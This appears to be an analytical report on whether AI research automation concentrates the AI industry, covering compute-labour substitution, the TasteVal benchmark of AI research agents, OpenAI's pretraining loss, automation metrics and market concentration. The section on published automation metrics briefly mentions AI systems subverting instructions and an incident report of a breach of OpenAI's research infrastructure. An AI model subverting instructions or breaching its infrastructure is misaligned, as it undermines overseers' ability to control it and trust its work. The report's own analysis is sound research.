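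Even perfect data from these years would describe human researchers, and AI researchers might be better at extrapolating from small tests, which would raise *x*. Suppose σ is 0.5, both firms have 100 units of labour, and their agents make each unit of compute a hundred times as productive. The leader's advantage then drops from 9.2 back to 1.8, because compute limits both firms less. If only the leader had such agents, its advantage would grow instead.

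No better estimate has yet settled the matter. Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on σ inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that the evidence is not overwhelming for any particular bottleneck, including experiments.

### How much compute goes to experiments

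Developers' budgets at least show that experiments are expensive. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training runs for released models used 9.6 percent of research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

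The remaining 77 to 90 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share for experiments, because it also covers synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The OpenAI figure is less certain still, because it relies on documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over two years. It also measures spending rather than calculations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

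These estimates suggest that research and experiments used up to nine times as much compute as final training runs at OpenAI in 2024, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed they used a third as much. The gap is partly due to definitions. OpenAI has not explained how it separates "training" from "research", and much of what it counted as training may have been experimental.

Serving customers has since taken a larger share of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between customers and research and development. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's spending on cloud compute that year at $16.3 billion. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, the rest of that half cost around $7.3 billion. That would be 45 percent of OpenAI's compute, down from about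 two thirds in 2024, even though spending on it rose by more than half. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, most of it still on research and training.

Figures for 2026 are less complete. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but growth in the total does not show how much goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more informative figure from OpenAI. The share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems for its own staff grew 100-fold in the six months to July, so it cannot have started above 1 percent. Research labour and experiments now compete for the same chips, as in the last row of the tenfold example.

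The leading developers are much closer together than in that example. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, had about 615,000. With this 2.8-to-1 lead in compute, raising each firm's labour from 1 unit to 100 would increase the larger firm's research output from 1.5 times the smaller firm's to 2.8 times if σ is 0.5, but reduce it from 1.8 times to 1.1 times if σ is 2. The gaps are far larger outside this group. OpenAI's research and development compute cost about 35 times as much as MiniMax's, although the two figures cover slightly different periods.

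### The supply of AI researchers

AI labour also needs compute to run the agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies this need and leaves out experiments. The paper objects to models that assume enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. If that were true, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

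Tadepalli distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Research can sustain its own acceleration without new chips or staff only if both improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace, and if only capability improves, the same chips must be spread over more tasks.

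Each kind of progress has to pass a test. Whenever cumulative research doubles, efficiency must at least double, and so must the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research. The two returns are

efficiency growth ÷ research input growth = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

and

rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × research input growth) = 3.45.

Both returns are above 1, but the first only barely. Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on how wide the range for each input is.

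The σ in this model measures how easily one research task can replace another. Whitfill and Wu's σ has a different meaning, so this one can't be compared with the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10. Tadepalli took the main value of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, from existing models of AI and economic growth. The near-even result also doesn't show whether experiments are a bottleneck, because the model doesn't include them.

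Tadepalli defines the supply of AI labour as efficiency multiplied by the compute the agents run on, so a developer with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the AI labour unless its agents are more efficient. An efficiency growth rate of 0.92 means that agents become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that pace, a follower would need to be two and a half years ahead of the leader in efficiency to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth is wide, so the required lead could be anywhere from about one year to more than five. Even a one-year lead would be hard for a company that is behind to achieve.

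Cunningham and colleagues study a similar question about acceleration without choosing a value for σ. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They roughly estimate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15 percent. Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is probably inflated. Even if that report is accepted, AI added about 9 percent per point between early 2025 and the spring of 2026. A developer one point ahead would therefore not have widened its lead through this feedback alone. But the effect has been getting stronger, and METR calls the calculation very loose.

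### From one developer to several

None of these studies models competition. Whitfill and Wu use data from four companies, but treat each as if it chose its staff and compute independently of the others. Tadepalli and Cunningham et al. describe the progress of a single developer or of the field as a whole. The tenfold example compares two such developers, and assumes that neither learns from the other and that both must make the same discoveries.

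A follower can skip some experiments that the leader has already run. Denain and Wu say that ideas can spread through publications, rumours and training on a leader's outputs, and that knowing something is possible helps a follower decide where to look. If the follower needed only a tenth as many experiments as the leader, one unit of its compute would go as far as ten of the leader's. But it would save nothing when looking for ideas that no one else had found.

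Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should therefore use a larger share of their research and development compute for final training runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to confirm the pattern.

Other evidence suggests that copying methods may help small developers less than it seems. Many improvements to algorithms help only in large training runs. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that explains a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 of that gain came from changes whose benefits depend on scale.

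Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. Suppose two developers know the same methods, so both have algorithms of quality 100, but one has 100 units of training compute and the other has 10. The first reaches a capability of 100 × 100 = 10,000 and the second reaches 10 × 10 = 100. A tenfold gap in compute becomes a hundredfold gap in capability. Estimates of σ don't capture this effect, because they concern how developers find better algorithms, not who can use them.

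The studies also leave out prices and customers, so they do not show how much of the gains would go to compute owners once developers bid against one another for compute. A developer that does a tenth as much research as the leader might survive by selling a cheaper model, or it might lose its customers within a year.

Developers could measure σ much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. The experiment would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI agents. An even cheaper method would be to ask a developer's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

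Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change for such a survey to reveal σ. With equal weights and equal starting amounts of each input, doubling the researchers raises research output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. Multiplying the researchers by ten would raise output by 82 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 333 percent if σ is 2. No manager has been able to try that with people, but a developer can do it with AI agents by running more copies.

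## Tests of AI systems that do AI research, and who may use them

A developer short of chips gains little from extra copies of an AI researcher unless the copies choose their experiments well. Most earlier tests could not isolate this skill because they scored an experiment's design together with the code that carried it out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two and compared AI systems with human experts on the same problems.

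### Claude against 24 experts

TasteVal's eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. The AI system under test, the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but never writes the code. A second system, the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment and reports back. Each attempt may use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours and must finish within 120 hours of elapsed time. The final score comes from test data that the Researcher never sees.

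Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had research experience in the relevant areas and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same Coder and limits, and without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed to reach it. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average of 2.30. GPT-4, from 2023, averaged 0.03. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

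These figures are imprecise because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude from task to task. The 95 percent interval is 1.15 to 4.37 for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 to 5.0 months for the recent doubling time. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's score. They keep the tasks secret to prevent developers from training on them, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

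The quality of models' final results has improved much more slowly than their speed in reaching them. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, and this trend has not accelerated. Newer models therefore match the expert much sooner, but they do not go on to beat the expert by a similar margin.

The models also have habits that a good supervisor would correct. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance between runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The models also invented little. Jaffe and Sherburn had another Claude model classify 540 of the AI systems' submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none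 either, and most of them, like the better AI submissions, combined published methods.

TasteVal's tasks are short and unusually easy to score, so its results probably overstate the models' ability. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, whereas researchers at a frontier developer often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the lower figure understates how the model would compare with people on equal terms, because the experts had been given the scoring rule.

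Other evidence suggests that models are weaker at choosing a problem worth solving, which TasteVal does not test. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent agreement among the researchers themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included tasks that depend on judgement in METR's tests of public models. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On Toner and colleagues' ladder, automation has advanced far on the rung for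 conducting experiments and much less on the two rungs above it.

### What saved compute is worth to a small developer

With a multiplier of 2.3, a laboratory with one chip could achieve in about 17 hours what would take a leading expert 40 hours on the same hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that this time saving is not equivalent to having a second chip. A bigger cluster can run more experiments at once, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results. A developer with few chips also cannot test a model that is too large for them, however well it chooses its experiments.

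For runs of this size, a small developer saves far more by replacing a human expert with AI than by using less chip time. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. At the paper's price of $2.50 an hour, the full 40 hours of chip time would account for $100 of this and the AI systems for the remaining $182. An expert's run cost $9,123, nearly all of it salary. Cutting the chip time from 40 hours to 17 saves less than $60, whereas replacing the expert saves almost $9,000.

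The proportions change for large experiments. Forty hours on a thousand chips would cost $100,000, so the same multiplier would save about $57,000 if it held at that size. The developers that run the largest experiments therefore stand to save the most money by using less compute.

Labs with equally skilled researchers get the same proportional gain from using the same agent. If a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower and both rent Opus 5.5, the leader can still do ten times as much experimental work. The follower catches up only to the extent that its researchers were less skilled than the leader's, because sharing an agent removes that difference. For example, if the leader's researchers match the TasteVal experts and the follower's are half as efficient, the leader starts with a 20-to-1 advantage in useful experiments, and the shared agent reduces it to 10 to 1.

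A follower might get further by paying for more reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting for the next result. It used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but total cost rose 53 percent, and the efficiency interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. If the effect is real, reasoning can replace some experiments, as a higher elasticity of substitution would imply. If the follower rents the agent, that reasoning also runs on the provider's chips, which leaves the follower's own chips free for experiments.

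### OpenAI's pretraining record

If AI agents speed up research this much, developers' models should be improving faster. The improvement might show up in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers seldom publish it, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports it for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that the figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he wants developers to use loss as a basis for shared safety limits.

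Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

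A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, over almost three years in which the products improved enormously. Conversely, the broader capability indexes kept by Epoch AI and METR show no break in trend in early 2026 to match the one in loss. Three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that using them better raises benchmark scores without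 changing the loss.

The record also does not show who or what produced the improvement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the break came from a backlog of human work, followed by larger training runs on computing power that was already available.

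The timing supports gw, at least for the start of the break. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, AI coding systems used at most 1 percent of OpenAI's research compute at the beginning of 2026, and the models released that February and March were in training before then. Even 1 percent of that much compute could have supported a lot of coding help, and AI may have contributed much more to later models such as GPT-6.2. But the loss figures alone are weak evidence that AI labour caused the acceleration.

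Similar doubts apply to METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index became roughly twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier jump, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic may have had the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later. METR saw internal evidence that might rule this out, but most of it is secret. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but it does not settle the matter either. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and the two companies measured it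 on different data.

### What developers publish about automation

Regular figures from inside the companies would help show how much of the research AI does. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, because each has weaknesses that others can offset. Some measure whether AI could do the research, through tests and randomised trials that compare people with and without it. Others track what happens in practice: how researchers spend their time, how many researchers there are, how compute is allocated, and how spending divides between capital and labour. A third group concerns oversight, such as which high-stakes decisions companies leave to AI, what permissions the systems have, how many defects turn up in their work, and how often they subvert instructions.

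OpenAI publishes more of these than any other developer, though usually in a different form from the one that Chan and colleagues suggest.

| Proposed metric | Closest public figures |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | OpenAI's success rates on tasks that its researchers delegate; similar data in Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon |
| Staff surveys | OpenAI's report on its researchers' views; Anthropic's survey for its February risk report |
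| Researchers' use of time | OpenAI's breakdown of where its researchers' time goes |
| Distribution of compute | Growth in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents |
| Capital share of research spending | OpenAI's and Anthropic's comparisons of internal AI use with staff costs |
| Subversion by AI systems | OpenAI's reports on single incidents, such as a breach of its research infrastructure in July |

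The comparisons with staff costs can only partly stand in for the capital share, because they include what the agents would cost to run but not the cost of the chips used to run experiments and train models.

How automated a company looks depends heavily on the measure used. OpenAI told Kahn that its agents did three days of work for every day by a human researcher (*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026). In November it reported that agents finish 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Naam instead looks at the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026). Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September, but Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes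 for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He discusses the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, a follower that rented such an agent would need people to check much of its work.

Nearly all these numbers come from companies with a stake in them. High figures can attract investors, and Anthropic sold shares to the public this autumn. Low figures can help show that a model is safe. In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence. OpenAI has been more cautious about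 its own numbers, warning in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with them because research has many possible bottlenecks.

The most useful figures for understanding the structure of the industry would be each developer's capital share and how it divides its compute. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect both in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide the differences between developers. None of the metrics their paper highlights measures how long a developer uses a model before selling access to it.

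### How much a delay matters

Nobody has tested how research agents affect competition. In TasteVal, each agent works alone towards a fixed target. An experiment on competition would have to give rival teams different models and numbers of chips, let them respond to each other, and run for months. In the meantime, researchers can use the agents' rate of improvement to estimate how far a delay in access would set a team back.

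If the compute multiplier doubles every *D* months, a developer whose best agent is *m* months older than the leader's is at a disadvantage of

2^(*m*/*D*)

in experimental efficiency. The table applies this to a leader with ten times as many chips as the follower. It assumes that TasteVal's trend continues and also holds for large clusters, and neither is certain.

| How far the follower's agent trails the leader's | Leader's advantage in useful experiments, doubling every 3 months | The same, doubling every 14 months |
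|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 10 |
| 3 weeks | 12 | 10 |
| 3 months | 20 | 12 |
| 6 months | 40 | 13 |
| 12 months | 160 | 18 |

At the pace of 2023 to 2025, a rival lost little by using a model that was a few months old. At the current pace, a six-month delay sets the follower back as much as losing three quarters of its chips. The gap is smaller by the slower trend in final scores, where an agent six months behind would score only about 25 percent lower, provided the follower could wait for it to finish.

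The top row of the table, **sold to everyone**, describes many of the best agents that outsiders can test. Anyone can rent Opus 5.5, and the TasteVal runs cost less than $300 each. But standard contracts bar customers from using a model to build a rival one, and the model may refuse some tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both declined to do one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Whatever the reason in that case, a provider can evidently withhold part of a model's research ability while selling the rest. The provider also runs the agent at cost while customers pay the list price, so it can afford more of the extra reasoning that made Opus 5.0 more efficient.

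OpenAI's loss chart includes an unreleased model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz reports that counting Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration there from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. It is much less clear how many months of advantage internal models give. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the internal models in METR's chart share dates with public ones and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points. Anthropic's models were improving by 29 points a year, so the difference is about three weeks of progress. However, each pair is probably two versions of the same underlying model, and the lead would be longer for a new generation that staff used well before its release.

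Rivals would also find it hard to detect a longer delay. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that knowing how its research works would help competitors, even without the model that does it.

If an open-weight model were as good at research as the best closed ones, no provider could refuse to rent it, raise its price or read its users' unfinished work. There is little evidence on how close open models come. TasteVal included three models from Moonshot and Z.ai, Chinese developers known for releasing their models' weights, but left them out of its trend because they were behind the frontier when they came out.

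*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a rough idea of the delay. It estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's model about seven to ten months later. On the three-month trend, an agent seven to ten months old would be five to ten times less efficient with experiments than the leader's newest. The estimate depends on subjective weights and general benchmarks, so open models could be further behind in research than it suggests, or closer.

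How quickly followers catch up also depends on where the improvements come from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of large models, a follower that copied a leader's methods would get only part of the gain, and would need equally good data to get the rest. It could use a rented or open-weight agent to improve its data, since selecting training data is among the skills that TasteVal tests.

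## Measured concentration across chips, cloud and models

A follower can rent research agents, download open-weight models or copy a leader's methods, but it still needs chips, and some steps in chipmaking have only one or two suppliers. Akimitsu measured concentration at each stage as of July 2026 using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

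| Stage | What the shares measure | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized firms with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model usage | Traffic on the service OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Revenue from cloud infrastructure, 2025 | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Suppliers' market shares | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Suppliers' market shares | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
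| Advanced packaging | TSMC's share | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML's share | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Advanced packaging joins a processor and its high-bandwidth memory into a working accelerator. Only model usage and cloud fall below the American threshold. Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, but one firm supplies about 86 percent of them, and that share alone implies a score of about 7,400.

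A high concentration score does not always mean that developers pay more. If an input makes up 1 percent of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises the product's cost by only 1 percent. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, but gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that the danger is a halt in supply rather than a higher price. Accelerators are a large part of a data centre's cost, so their main supplier can also put pressure on developers by raising prices.

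### Where the boundaries of each market lie

The figure of 1,150 is based on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that this traffic can mislead, because most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Chinese models had about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in July, but that isn't a measure of their share of the world market.

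The cloud index covers revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including machines that run ordinary websites and databases. A frontier developer looking for tens of thousands of accelerators in one place has fewer suppliers to choose from than the index suggests.

Akimitsu defines the chip stages much more narrowly, each as a single step that customers cannot work around. He argues that his broad definition of cloud makes his results conservative, since a narrower one would give a higher score. This is true for cloud alone, but his main finding is that concentration rises towards the raw inputs, and a low score for cloud makes that rise look steeper. A broad definition of models has the same effect. In its review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models, and four firms of equal size would score 2,500, well above the threshold.

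Concentration measured by usage can also differ greatly from concentration measured by revenue, because prices vary so much. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which promotes open models, put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60 percent of the leader's price. If a cheap developer handles 60 percent of requests and an expensive one handles 40 percent at ten times the price, the concentration index is 5,200 by usage. By revenue, the expensive developer has 87 percent of the market and the concentration index is about 7,700.

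Counting models makes the industry look more fragmented. Akimitsu used Epoch AI's list of 164 frontier models released in 2025, which gives an index of about 490 by developer, roughly the same as for 20 equal-sized firms. But a developer that releases five middling models counts five times as much as one that releases a single excellent model. By country, the index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, though the latest figure is based on only 23 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 2025 models and American ones 68, which implies an index of about 4,100 for that year.

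None of these measures directly captures capability.

### Counting relationships instead of sales

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) measured concentration by counting business relationships. The researchers started with 36 model providers and searched month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs published since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract each investment, supply deal or partnership from more than 13,000 documents. When they checked 50 of these relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail, one had the wrong status, and they could not verify the other four.

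A company's share is its fraction of all the relationships between companies, counted once a month. On Akimitsu's scale, the index is about 540 for computing hardware, 360 for models, 260 for data and 200 overall. These scores are far lower than his, partly because the network includes thousands of customers and investors as well as suppliers. A small pilot project also counts as much as a billion-dollar contract. The ranking of the three inputs, in which hardware is the most concentrated, is more informative than the scores.

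Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies join the network. Their figures only partly support this. From the end of 2023 to June 2026, the share of relationships held by the top tenth of companies tended to rise, as did the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. But the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI also rose, which means the HHI, another measure of concentration, fell.

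A made-up example shows how the top tenth of companies can gain share while the HHI falls. At first there are ten companies, one with 28 percent of the relationships and nine with 8 percent each. Later there are a hundred, of which ten have 8 percent each and the other ninety share the remaining 20 percent. The top tenth's share has risen from 28 percent to 80 percent, while the HHI has dropped from 1,360 to about 640. The AI industry may be changing in a similar way, with a larger group of big companies at the centre and many more small ones around them, which makes it hard to call the industry simply more or less concentrated.

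Relationship counts also miss the suppliers that are hardest to replace, because a monopolist may have few customers. In the hardware part of the network, Nvidia has links to 165 companies outside its own cluster of close partners. TSMC has only 27 such links, although it does 90 percent of advanced packaging, and ASML is not in the top ten.

### How close the leaders are

The leading frontier developers are very close in capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, although neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee when Epoch AI tested them on its own work, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

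In the previous round of releases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic's models were recently improving by 29 points a year, so the two-point gap is less than a month of progress. OpenAI was ahead in mathematics, but Anthropic led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, which is closer to the daily work of AI research.

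Google's position is harder to judge. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared new models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and AI research. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. They considered Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated. If one developer's automated researchers had already given it a decisive advantage, its released models should be pulling away across most subjects, but no developer's models are doing so.

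### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the two groups of followers overlap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag in days. He compared each one with the first closed model on public sale to match its score on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

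The measured lag depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days. These figures show no clear trend.

Other measurements suggest that the gap was once much larger. On four benchmarks scored by SemiAnalysis, Llama 2, the leading open model of 2023, scored 39.9 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o, at 94.1 to 95.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on an Artificial Analysis index, shows the lag peaking at almost ten months around the release of DeepSeek V3, then shrinking to two to three and a half months. The two sources differ so much on DeepSeek V3 because the chart measures the time since the first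 closed model with an equal score, while SemiAnalysis compares its score with that of GPT-4o, a newer closed model.

More recently, Epoch AI has found that the gap widened slightly. Its earlier measurement, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates to October 2025, put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on Epoch AI's index. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points. The gap therefore widened while developers were handing more of their research to AI. But one month is a small difference on a measure that jumps with every release, and Mozilla found a gap of only 5 points on 1 September.

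Mozilla also used METR's data on the length of task that models can complete, and put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models were catching up on this measure.

Open models are further behind in at least one specialised skill, cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model in this area. Britain's government AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A general index may likewise understate how far open models trail in AI research, but nobody has published a comparable figure for that.

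The public evidence doesn't show that automation has left followers further behind in time. But the same lag in time can mean a larger gap in capability if the frontier advances faster. A follower four months behind trails by 5 points if the frontier advances by 15 points a year, and by 10 if it advances by 30. On TasteVal's recent trend, Kimi's 93-day lag would be about as big a setback as losing half a cluster, if it lags as far behind in research as it does in general.

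### Why followers keep up

Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that the industry concentrates because the field progresses by building larger models, which rewards companies with capital, data and infrastructure, and each round of investment makes the next easier. This fits the chip industry and the small number of leading developers. But if nothing offset these growing advantages, followers should be falling steadily behind.

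In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April, examines how companies with less compute might offset that disadvantage. They could make their own discoveries, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

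Followers' own discoveries probably don't help them catch up, because leaders can run more experiments and some discoveries are worth more at larger scale. Leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI notes that the companies with the most compute developed many of the most important ideas, including reasoning models. But a company short of compute has good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a leader risks more when it tries something new in a huge training run. DeepSeek has produced several influential methods.

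Copying methods is often quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

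Copying still takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights and methods. MiniMax and Z.ai spend a large share of their compute on experiments, which suggests that copying does not spare them most of the research.

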